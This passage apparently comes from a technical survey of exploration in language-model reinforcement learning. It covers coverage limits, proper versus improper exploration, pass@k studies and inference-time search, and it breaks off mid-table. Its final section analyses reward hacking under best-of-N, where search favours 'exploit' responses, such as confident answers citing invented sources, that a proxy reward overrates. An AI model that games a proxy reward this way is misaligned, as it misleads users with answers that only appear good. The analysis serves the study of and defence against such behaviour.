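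If a checker could confirm each token before the model moved on, the learner would need about two draws per token, or 40 in all. But usually the response is scored only once it is complete, so the learner has to infer which early choices lead to good endings.

Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling needs a number of samples that grows polynomially with token-level coverage instead of sequence-level coverage. It works backwards, learning to choose the last token first, then the one before it, and so on to the beginning. At each position it collects a small set of informative partial responses and repeatedly returns to them to try other continuations. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bound on the number of samples does not depend on the number of possible steps.

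The guarantee also assumes that the best policy is itself a token-by-token linear softmax model, which applies the linear softmax formula to each next token instead of the whole response. A reward that is linear in the features does not ensure this, because the right weight for an opening line depends on an exponential average over all possible continuations, and that average need not be linear in the features of the opening line. Foster and colleagues consider the assumption fairly minimal but describe the result as a proof of concept, since its dependence on other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

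In practice, the guide to early choices is often a learned model that scores unfinished responses. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how accurate it has to be. They study sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many partial responses together:

1. Extend each partial response by one step, using the reference model.
2. Weight it by the ratio of its new score to its score before the step.
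3. Draw a new set of the same size, with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

A perfect guide would score every partial response at exactly the average of its scores one step later. The Bellman error ε measures the departure from this, so ε = 0.1 allows the two numbers to differ by a factor of up to 1.1. Zhu and Lu prove that for T steps, any sampler that has to draw each step of the response it returns needs time on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case:

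| Steps | Error of 10% per step | Error of 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 760 |

If the only guarantee is that the score changes by at most a factor of two at each step, the corresponding figure for 100 steps is about 10²⁰. A rough guide can therefore greatly reduce computation, but the computation stays polynomial in length only if the guide's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

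A polynomial amount of computation can still be very large. For 100 steps, a 1 per cent error and scores that at most double or halve at each step, Zhu and Lu's guarantee requires about 12 million partial responses to bring the output within a total-variation distance of 0.1 of the target, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. The search also needs a guide, and if developers train it on the reference model's own samples and none of them succeeds, the guide has no examples of success to learn from.

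### What reinforcement learning does to pass@k

Researchers usually test whether training goes beyond the reference model by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training has taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model should still score higher even when both versions get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on mathematics and programming. The comparison covered several model families and training algorithms, all using verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models caught up with or overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly concentrates probability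 on solutions the starting model can already produce.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Know Thy Reasoner*, where they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. Pass@16 was 90.0 per cent for the base version of Qwen-3 4B and 68.9 per cent for the version trained with verifiable rewards. For OLMo-3 7B, the figures were 85.1 and 72.0 per cent. The trained versions write much longer answers, so some of the gap may come from answers that reached the token limit, even though Choraria and colleagues gave these versions a larger one.

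Training can also lose solutions the starting model had. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), the losses were concentrated on problems the starting model rarely solved. If a correct solution appears once in 500 draws, only 1.6 per cent of batches of eight contain one. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights, so the solution can disappear before the algorithm has reinforced it. Zhou's remedy is to train normally on problems the starting model often solves and keep the policy close to that model on those it rarely solves. Across three training runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO, both with a single attempt per problem and with many.

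*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit to the KL penalty instead. The tilted distribution gives no probability to a response the reference model cannot produce. The paper removes this restriction by reversing the direction of the divergence.

Their diagnosis is doubtful, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. Their penalty coefficient was only 0.001, so with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the tilted distribution would multiply that answer's probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to the wrong ones. The best policy would almost always be right even if the reference model were right once in 10⁴⁰⁰ draws. If a trained policy does worse, the cause is more likely that it never sampled the correct answer than that the penalty held it back.

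They trained two Qwen2.5 models and selected the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the starting model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. On these problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method had a pass@1024 of 35.0 per cent for the 2024 competition and 47.9 per cent for 2025. Ordinary GRPO also solved some of them, with a pass@1024 of 25.0 and 16.6 per cent respectively.

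The comparison is biased, so it is not clear evidence of new abilities. The starting model scores zero because Deng and colleagues chose problems it had failed to solve. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 36 per cent chance of failing 2,048 times in a row, and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in a fresh set of 1,024. A fair comparison would give the starting model new attempts too. There were also very few problems in this group, since the starting model's overall score implies that it included at most six of the 30 from 2024.

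AIME is also a weak test at large k because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. The starting model's pass@1024 on the 2025 problems was 65 per cent. The model was surely not guessing uniformly, but one correct number among a thousand attempts is weak evidence that it can solve the problem. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for results on programming tasks, where the answer is a working program.

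Longer training may also help. Tuyls and colleagues point to *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), in which prolonged training raised pass@k above the starting model's on a variety of reasoning tasks. *ProRL* periodically resets the reference model to a recent policy, which lets the policy move further from the starting model in total, as in the earlier calculation for REBEL.

### Rewarding partial progress

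The hidden-response construction is hard because every failure looks the same, so giving credit for partial progress could make rare solutions much easier to find. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tried this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A second copy of the model compared each attempt with a human-written solution, which the model being trained never saw, and scored the attempt's progress from 1 to 5.

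Some runs scored the whole answer, while others scored it step by step. The table gives pass@16 on new problems after this stage:

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | ExpRL, whole answer | ExpRL, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.3% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 80.3% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| HMMT | 68.4% | 67.6% | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 54.3% |

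Both versions beat the starting model on all four benchmarks, though by less than a point on AIME 2026. The benefit lasted through a second stage of ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards. After that stage, the step-by-step version solved 63.4 per cent of AIME 2026 problems on a single attempt, compared with 58.8 per cent for a model that had GRPO in both stages.

Much of the help in ExpRL came from outside the model. The judge's average error rate on mathematics was 17.8 per cent when it could compare an answer with the solution to the same problem, 39.2 per cent when it had no solution, and 50.4 per cent, about chance level, when it had the solution to a different problem. ExpRL therefore shows that training can build on information the starting model lacks, which is different from finding rare solutions unaided.

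Training on easier problems first can help in a similar way, because the skills learned may make success on harder ones less rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

### The same novelty bonus in search and training

Most studies of exploration change several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the search for new responses helped. Tuyls and colleagues tested one measure of novelty, first with a fixed model and then in training.

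The fixed-model test used 6,400 responses to each problem, or 8,192 for AIME 2025. Each response's representation was the average of the network's last-layer activations over its tokens, compressed to 512 numbers. The algorithm, RepExp, picks one response at random, then repeatedly adds the one most novel compared with those already picked, using essentially the same formula as SpannerSampling. Only the picked responses go to the verifier. The baseline picks at random from the same pool.

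For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved verifier efficiency by over 50 per cent on four of the five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, one of programming problems and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. This efficiency depends on the average number of responses the verifier checks before it finds a correct one. The benefit was generally largest on hard problems. Weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their activations are a poor guide to which differences between responses matter. RepExp also failed to help when the pool of responses came from high-temperature sampling. Such sampling makes unlikely tokens more common, which can produce incoherent text that looks novel but is no closer to correct.

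The saving was much larger for a protein model. RepExp needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein among 2,048 candidates, compared with 240 for random selection. The checks used software predictions of the protein's structure as a substitute for laboratory tests, so the result shows what the method might save when each check is slow and expensive.

RepExp cannot make up for poor coverage, because it can only choose from the pool of responses already sampled. A response with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1 per cent chance of being among 6,400 draws. Tuyls and colleagues also tried adding the bonus to each token's score during generation, which changes what the model is likely to write. On the 200 hardest solvable problems in the MATH benchmark, this method did worse than ordinary sampling at first but overtook it after about 512 to 640 attempts. They tested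 it with only one model and one task.

The training experiments added the novelty bonus to GRPO's reward for a correct answer. The bonus measures how much each response differs from the others in its batch, and incorrect responses can earn it too. Ordinary GRPO improved Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k for small k but reduced it below the starting model's for large k. With the bonus, the trained model matched or beat the starting model at large k and lost little at small k. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO, so it needed about a third as many attempts.

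They also measured how likely the starting model was to write each trained model's answers to MATH problems. GRPO's answers were more likely than the starting model's own, as one would expect if training only concentrates probability on familiar solutions. Answers from the model trained with the bonus were less likely. This is good evidence that the bonus changes what the model writes. It doesn't establish that the model found new ways to solve problems, because unfamiliar wording can lower the probability of a familiar argument.

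### When exploration makes things worse

An exploration method that helps one model can harm another. Choraria and colleagues compared 16 independent attempts with two methods that spend part of the budget on different openings and the rest on improving them. Both methods generate 32 short openings and keep six varied ones. If an attempt fails, one method goes back to a token where the model was uncertain and tries another continuation. The other has the model criticise the failed attempt and write a new one. The table gives pass@16:

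| Model | Independent attempts | Branching at uncertain tokens | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen-3 4B instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Nemotron-3 30B instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |
| OLMo-3 7B instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |

Choraria and colleagues attribute the results to differences in diversity. Base models try many different approaches, so restricting them to six openings can exclude the one that works. Models with further training vary less, so they lose less from the restriction.

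Their theory gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. If six of the 16 attempts go to finding approaches, using the other ten on the best one helps only if each of those attempts is worth at least 1.6 ordinary attempts, on a logarithmic scale. For a model that succeeds on 10 per cent of ordinary attempts, the best approach would have to succeed at least 15.5 per cent of the time, and the model would have to identify it.

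The explanation does not fit every case. OLMo's base model also gives more varied answers than its instruct version, yet both methods helped it. Nemotron's instruct version often ran out of tokens, which may have exaggerated its gains. Choraria and colleagues also found that changing the prompt altered the results substantially, so diversity probably explains only part of the results.

A small training experiment supported the same conclusion. The base version of Qwen-3 1.7B went from 10 to 27 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, but reached only 16 per cent when its training answers came from the branching method. The version with further training reached 61 per cent with ordinary training and 59 per cent with the branching method. There were only 128 test problems, and the researchers did not tune the branching method for training, but the gap between the base model's two results is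 large.

### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers call it sharpening when training makes a model's existing solutions more likely, and discovery when it produces solutions the model did not have. Which term applies depends partly on how many samples one draws, because even 2,048 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 700 at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A new solution can also consist of familiar steps. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as a few decisions the base model would not make. Suppose a proof depends on three decisions, and the starting model makes each correctly 1 per cent of the time. It then produces the whole proof once in a million samples. If training raises each probability to 50 per cent, the model produces the proof once in eight samples. Training has only made each correct decision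 more likely, but the model can now find a proof that it could not find in practice before.

Ordinary reinforcement learning in these experiments looks mostly like sharpening, and it sometimes loses rare solutions. Novelty bonuses and partial credit let models solve more problems within a practical number of attempts, which is a modest form of discovery. But the experiments did not show that the starting model would have needed millions of draws to find these solutions, so the results are compatible with the coverage limit that Foster and colleagues proved.

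## Whether the policy that explores must be one that training can produce

Poor coverage limits every method that Foster and colleagues consider. They also prove a limit that applies only when every scored response is a plain sample from a policy in the class being trained. They call this kind of exploration proper and any other kind improper. In learning theory, "improper" means going outside a given class and doesn't imply that the method is mistaken.

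### The definition

Let Π be the class of policies that training can produce, here the linear softmax policies π_θ with θ in some allowed set Θ. An algorithm is proper if, each time it requests a score for a response y to a prompt x,

y ~ π_θ(·|x) for some θ in Θ

where ~ means "is a random draw from". The learner can choose a different θ for every response and can base the choice on all earlier responses and scores.

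Any algorithm that explores by minimising a loss over Π is proper, because it samples from the policy in Π with the lowest loss and requests scores for those samples. Online DPO and XPO both work this way. Changing the loss, for example by using a better exploration bonus, can change which policy is selected, but that policy is still in Π.

Choosing which samples to score is enough to make an algorithm improper. Suppose there is one feature, and responses A, B and C have feature values of 0, ½ and 1 and equal probabilities under the reference model. Under any linear softmax policy, the probability of B is the geometric mean of the other two, so if A and C are equally likely, all three must have probability 1/3. Now suppose a learner already has plenty of scores for B, so it samples from the reference model and discards every B it draws. Half the scored responses are then A and half are C.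 No linear softmax policy has this distribution, even though the reference model that generated the samples is itself a linear softmax policy.

SpannerSampling is improper for this reason in its first phase, when it discards familiar pairs. It is also improper in its second phase, because truncation and rejection sampling produce a distribution outside the class. Discarding a response after scoring it does not make an algorithm improper, but the learner has already used a label on that response.

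### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 4.1 of the paper depends on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that the time any randomised algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows roughly exponentially with the number of clauses. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables in each clause can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false.

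If the conjecture is true, no proper algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal linear softmax policy within both of these budgets:

- The number of scores is polynomial in the number of features d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The largest reward here is 1, so the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β). The second budget therefore allows enough samples to find a rare response by brute force. Under the theorem, the learner may also sample from any π_θ it chooses, and the result still holds if each sample comes with its exact log-probability.

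SpannerSampling keeps to both budgets. The proper algorithms discussed so far each keep to only one:

| Algorithm | Exploration | Within the budget for scores? | Within the budget for computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Proper | No | Yes |
| XPO | Proper | Yes | No, if the conjecture is true |
| SpannerSampling | Improper | Yes | Yes |

The obstacle to efficient proper exploration is therefore computation, because good exploring policies exist within the class but can be very hard to find. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a similar result on data requirements for a slightly modified XPO. For linear softmax models, the amount of data this algorithm needs depends on the number of features and on how clearly the best response stands out, but not on coverage.

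### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem with d variables, each either +1 or −1, and m clauses. Each clause lists values for up to k of the variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause if it matches all of them. The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can even roughly approximate the best answer in every case.

Foster and colleagues turn the puzzle into an alignment problem with a single prompt:

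1. Each clause becomes a response. Its feature for each variable in the clause is the listed value divided by k, and its other features are zero.
2. One more response, the null response, has only zero features and a reward of zero.
3. The reference model gives the clauses a total probability of exp(−1/β), split evenly, and gives the rest to the null response.
4. The hidden weights θ* are an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The reward of a response is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights.

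Suppose every clause has three variables and β is 0.05. The reference model produces a clause about once in 485 million draws. If a policy's weights θ satisfy a clause, the weighted sum of the clause's features is 1, and the policy multiplies the clause's reference probability by exp(20), or about 485 million, before normalisation. If θ has the wrong value for one of the three variables, the sum drops to 1/3 and the multiplier is about 600,000 times smaller.

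A policy whose weights satisfy half of the clauses therefore produces a clause a third of the time, and one whose weights satisfy 1 per cent of them does so about 1 per cent of the time. If the weights get one variable wrong in every clause, the policy produces a clause only once in about 600,000 draws. A proper learner gets useful responses often only if its weights already solve much of the puzzle.

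Suppose a proper algorithm could keep to both budgets. Someone with a puzzle to solve could run it on the corresponding alignment problem. They could not work out the true rewards, which depend on the unknown best assignment, so they would report a score of zero every time, which is correct for the null response.

If the algorithm ever uses a policy that produces clauses fairly often, the signs of that policy's weights give a good assignment. If it never does, the reported zeros are probably all correct, so the algorithm must end with a nearly optimal policy, whose weights also give a good assignment. Either way, the person gets a good answer quickly, which contradicts the conjecture.

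This argument needs the limit on scores. "Fairly often" means with a probability above one divided by four times the number of scores. If the algorithm could use a huge number of scores, this probability could be tiny, and the assignment might be too poor to give a contradiction.

An improper learner can avoid the difficulty by drawing hundreds of millions of responses from the reference model, discarding the null ones and scoring any clause that appears. A proper learner can find the same clause this way, but it can only request a score for a fresh sample, which will almost certainly be null.

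### How much the premises matter

The theorem is a worst-case result, and its hard cases use extremely small values of β. In the proof, k grows with log d, and β is proportional to 1/k² and smaller still when the best assignment satisfies few clauses. With 4,096 features and the unspecified constants in k set to 1, β would be about 0.0013, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. exp(1/β) would then be about 10³³³, so a budget polynomial in that number is useless to either kind of learner. The theorem describes how the required resources grow, and little can be concluded from it about a model of any particular size.

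The distinction matters most at intermediate levels of coverage. If the coverage coefficient is 1,000, a proper learner can score a few thousand samples. If it is a million, drawing a few million samples may be feasible, but paying people to label them all would not be. If it is a trillion, even sampling would probably take too much compute.

Real features also come from pre-training, and there is no reason to expect them to encode a hard logic puzzle. When they don't, proper exploration can work well. The novelty bonus that Tuyls and colleagues added to GRPO keeps exploration proper, because the learner still scores every response it samples. The bonus reduced the number of attempts needed on three mathematics benchmarks, from threefold on AIME 2024 to more than thirteenfold on the benchmark with the largest reduction.

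The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed. Whether exploration is proper depends on the class of policies, and a transformer that can change its features can represent many distributions that a linear softmax policy cannot. It might represent the half-A, half-C distribution from the earlier example, and sampling from that distribution would then be proper. Theorem 4.1 would not rule out efficient exploration with this larger class, but no one has shown that ordinary training would find the right policy.

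Foster and colleagues leave open whether training could explore efficiently with a different class of policies, perhaps one based on another form of regularisation. Such classes seem worth investigating, since truncation, a fairly simple change to the linear softmax formula, already helps.

### Exploring outside the class and training within it

The theorem restricts only the policies that explore, so the final policy can have any form. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can turn a near-optimal policy of any form into a linear softmax policy by sampling from it and fitting the softmax policy to the samples by maximum likelihood, which requires no further scores. The same step would work after improper exploration, so a learner could explore outside the class and still end with a policy inside it. However, the running time grows with the number of possible responses, so the method is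 useful in a proof but impractical for a language model.

Some practical training systems explore improperly by this definition, although their designers do not describe them that way. For instance, Asghari and colleagues label only the most informative pair from each set of sixteen responses. The policy being trained generates all sixteen, but the labelled pairs do not follow its distribution.

They also tested a version that labels two of the sixteen responses at random. This is equivalent to drawing two responses and labelling both, so it is proper if the class consists of policies that sample only from the five most likely tokens at each step, as both versions do. The two versions update the policy in much the same way, but choosing the most informative pair gave clearly better results for the same number of labels.

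This is the closest available comparison of the two kinds of exploration, and the improper kind did better. The version with selected pairs also used a larger final stage in its reward model, which complicates the comparison, but that change did not improve the other algorithms. The result is not evidence for Theorem 4.1, because a pool of sixteen is far too small to uncover very rare responses.

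When the model is fixed, Tuyls and colleagues filter a large pool of responses, which is an improper method. For training they use the bonus, which is proper and which they consider more practical and efficient than filtering inside the training loop. They expect that changing how responses are sampled would help too.

### Slow answers and silent failures

Improper exploration can leave the developer with a slow final policy. SpannerSampling's final policy, for example, draws more samples per answer as the coverage coefficient grows. A coefficient of a million may be acceptable while collecting a few thousand labels, but not for a chatbot that answers millions of questions.

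The rejection sampler can also fail without any sign. Its guarantee requires a threshold of at least four times the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its reference probability. In the earlier toy case with β = 0.1, that ratio is 1,834, so the threshold should be about 7,300.

Suppose the designer does not know the coverage, sets the threshold to 10 and allows a failure rate of 5 per cent. The sampler draws only 175 responses to estimate the normalising constant. In more than nine runs in ten, none of them is the right response, so the estimate is about twelve times too low and the sampler soon accepts an ordinary response. In most of the other runs, it rejects all 175 candidates and returns a plain draw from the reference model, as the pseudocode specifies. Overall, the sampler returns the right response about 1 per cent of the time instead of 92 per cent. Its answers look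 like those of the reference model, so the designer might conclude that exploration had found nothing useful.

### Targets that a token-by-token policy cannot represent

A developer could try to speed up answers by distilling the final policy into an ordinary language model. But if the policy reweights whole responses, there may be no equivalent model that uses the same features and generates one token at a time.

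Foster and colleagues prove this with an example in which each response has two tokens. The first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The features are the same for A and B, and they are the same for every complete response except BC. If β is 1 and the reward of BC is 5.7 higher than that of the others, the tilted distribution gives BC a probability of 99 per cent.

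A token-by-token linear softmax policy can't make B more likely than A, because their features are the same. It chooses B half the time, so it produces BC at most 50 per cent of the time, however much distillation data the developer uses. The policy over whole responses does better because it compares complete responses, and BC as a whole has distinct features.

This limit also comes from the fixed features. Any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities, so a network that learned a suitable new feature could choose B almost every time. The feature would have to reflect how well a response starting with B can end. Fine-tuning the whole network may learn such a feature, but the theory does not guarantee it.

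The same mismatch is also a problem for proper exploration. If Π consists of policies over whole responses, a language model may have no direct way to sample from them, even though Theorem 4.1 treats such samples as given. Token-by-token policies are easy to sample from, but a class made up of them may not contain the best policy.

### Learning from responses the policy would not write

Even when a policy can represent the target, it may learn little from responses it would be unlikely to write itself. One reason, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that text from another source may never contain the mistakes that build up as a model continues from its own earlier text, whereas training on the model's own responses covers them. But the survey also notes that training on its own responses does not reliably add useful behaviour that the model rarely produces.

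Some experiments support the concern. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on responses from a different model, aya-3B. This improved scores over the starting model by at most 1.7 points, and often left them flat or slightly worse. When EuroLLM-9B trained on its own responses, it did better in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality. However, aya-3B is a smaller model, so this comparison alone does not rule out a difference in quality.

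*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. It reports that distilling expert solutions into the model often limits how much later reinforcement learning can improve it, and that using these solutions as data during reinforcement learning makes training unstable.

These comparisons change more than the source of the responses, but Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the source. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the next-token probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The student model wrote the training text in some runs, and the teacher wrote it in others. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with the student's text and 73 per cent with the teacher's.

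The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. With the forward divergence, accuracy was between 71 and 73 per cent whichever model wrote the text. With the backward divergence, it ranged from 35 to 72 per cent, and in further tests this objective worked better with the student's own text. The student's text also improved results on harder versions of the arithmetic task under both objectives, but that advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

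So how well a model learns from another policy's text can depend on the training objective. Fine-tuning on samples from an improper policy minimises the forward divergence, so the results are encouraging for that kind of distillation. The students in the main experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which a rejection sampler does not provide. But Piskorz and colleagues reached the same broad conclusions when they estimated the divergence from sampled tokens.

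The concern is also weaker when the learner only filters a model's own responses. SpannerSampling draws all its responses from the reference model. Asghari and colleagues select from samples of the current policy and update the policy only on responses it produced. Expert solutions and another model's responses are usually much further from what the policy would write.

### Labels that teach nothing

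Proper exploration avoids many of these problems, because the policy that explores can also answer users directly and learns from its own responses. Its main risk is wasting labels. Qu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in the training set DAPO-MATH-17K, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems. Across 17,000 problems, that is more than 270,000 checks that would give GRPO no learning signal. The waste is mostly computation when a program checks the answers, but it would be prohibitively expensive with human experts.

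Several changes that still relied on the policy's own exploration did not solve this. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, made no more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the policy became increasingly random. Training directly for pass@k did not help either, and larger values of k gave worse results. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, progress on the hard problems was faster at first but levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to keep improving on problems the policy already solves.

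These results are evidence against adding randomness to individual tokens more than against proper exploration in general. Tuyls and colleagues instead use a bonus that compares whole responses, but it still requires a score for every sample, including those that turn out to be redundant.

Qu and colleagues' method changes the prompt instead. It adds the opening of a human-written solution to a hard problem, instructs the model to build on it, and trains on a mixture of these guided prompts and the original ones. The model never trains on the human text as a target. Exploration is proper for the guided prompt because the responses are sampled directly from the current policy, but the same responses would be improper for the original prompt, where the model would rarely find that opening on its own.

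This raised pass@8 on the hard problems by about 13 per cent compared with mixing in easier problems. On standard competition benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48 per cent for the starting model to as much as 58 per cent. The improvement carried over to prompts without guidance, so the model had learned more than how to finish someone else's solution. But the method requires a solution to each hard problem in advance, so it can't be used on problems no one has solved.

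## Reward hacking when responses are selected

Once a system is deployed, it usually has only a fixed proxy reward, and choosing the response with the highest proxy reward favours whatever the proxy overrates. This can do serious damage even when the proxy is nearly always accurate. Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Kind of response | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
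|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

An exploit might be a confident answer that cites an invented source. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever it draws one, and otherwise returns a good response if it has one:

| N | Chance of returning a good response | Chance of returning an exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
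|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 64% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks at N = 38 and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Yet the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.002, so a developer who tested it on random responses would think it was very accurate.

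### Why a small average error gives little protection

The mean squared error, MSE below, describes the proxy on responses the reference model typically gives, but search returns a different mix. Huang and colleagues connect the two through average-case coverage, the mean of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π:

C_avg(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x)

It equals 1 for the reference model itself, about 10 for a policy that always gives a good response, and 1,000 for one that always gives an exploit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error on the responses of π is at most

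√(C_avg(π) · MSE)

For the policy that always gives a good response, this limit is 0.14, and the actual error is 0.1. For the policy that always gives an exploit, the limit is 1.4, which is larger than the whole range of rewards, so it gives no protection.

Best-of-N can return a response only if it has drawn it, so it returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference model does. Its average-case coverage is therefore at most N, and the proxy's average error on its output is at most √(N · MSE). This is the second term in Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret of best-of-N, measured against a comparison policy π*. With rewards between 0 and 1, and without constants, the bound is

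C_avg(π*) · log(1/√MSE) / N + √(N · MSE)

The first term falls as N grows because the samples are more likely to include a response as good as those of π*. The second rises because a larger search reaches rarer responses, on which the proxy may be badly wrong. In the example, using the two terms to choose N gives about 79, and the average true reward at that N is 0.92. That is a reasonable choice, but developers rarely know the coverage and the error, which are both needed for the calculation.

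Even with the best N, this guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the cube root of the MSE. Huang and colleagues compare it with a limit that applies to every algorithm. For any coverage level C of at least 16, there is some combination of true and proxy reward for which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · MSE)

If C is 100 and the MSE is 0.002, this limit is 0.11, however many samples the algorithm draws. Dividing the MSE by 1,000 divides the limit by about 32, but divides the guarantee for best-of-N by only 10.

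Huang and colleagues show that the gap is not just a weakness of the proof. For every N, they construct a problem with good average-case coverage on which the regret of best-of-N is about the cube root of the MSE. Another construction reproduces the growth with √N. Because they fix N before choosing the problem, no rule that sets N from the coverage and the MSE alone can close the gap. Each problem may still have some N that works well.

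Best-of-N does better if the worst-case coverage coefficient is also small. The first term then falls exponentially in N, and with a well-chosen N the regret matches the general limit apart from a logarithmic factor. The three-response example meets this condition, since the policy that always gives a good response has a coefficient of about 10 both in the worst case and on average. The sharper analysis gives an N of about 31, where the true reward is 0.950, close to the peak of 0.954.

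### Making the penalty independent of N

N does two jobs in best-of-N. A larger N finds better candidates, but it also removes the only protection against the proxy's mistakes. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate parameter β. It aims for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β · (C_avg(π) − 1)/2

The subtracted quantity is β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. It directly penalises the coverage term that limits how wrong the proxy can be. The solution is

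π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x,y) − c)/β}

where c is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm drops responses that score below the cutoff and gives the others weight in proportion to how far they are above it. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the average weight, max{0, (r̂ − c)/β}, over these responses is 1.
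3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R_max − c)/β.
4. Return the first response accepted. If none of N draws is accepted, return one more plain draw.

In the example with β = 0.04, the cutoff is 0.501. The algorithm never accepts an ordinary response, accepts a good one 80 per cent of the time and always accepts an exploit. But good responses are 99 times as common as exploits, so it nearly always accepts a good one first. The target distribution's average true reward is 0.988, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N.

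More samples make the estimate of c more accurate and the algorithm less likely to run out of draws, but they do not change the target. The target's average-case coverage is about 10 for any N, while that of best-of-N reaches about 400 at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues call the resulting property scaling-monotonic. They note that performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level.

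The developer still has to choose β:

| β | Average true reward of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.04 | 0.988 |
| 0.014 | 0.983 |
| 0.001 | 0.891 |
| 0.0001 | 0 |

A very large β barely improves on a single draw, and a very small one always returns an exploit. Between these extremes, the results are not very sensitive to β. The theoretically recommended value is √(MSE/C_avg), which is 0.014 here. It guarantees regret within a constant factor of the general limit, a guarantee best-of-N cannot give. However, ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 500 draws at β = 0.014, while best-of-N performs best with 38.

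### What happened on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses to each prompt from several small language models and repeatedly took subsets of them to simulate searches of different sizes. One of their tests used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, with two of the proxies being OASST, a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ArmoRM. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from a single draw when each method could use 8,192 samples:

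| Reference model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
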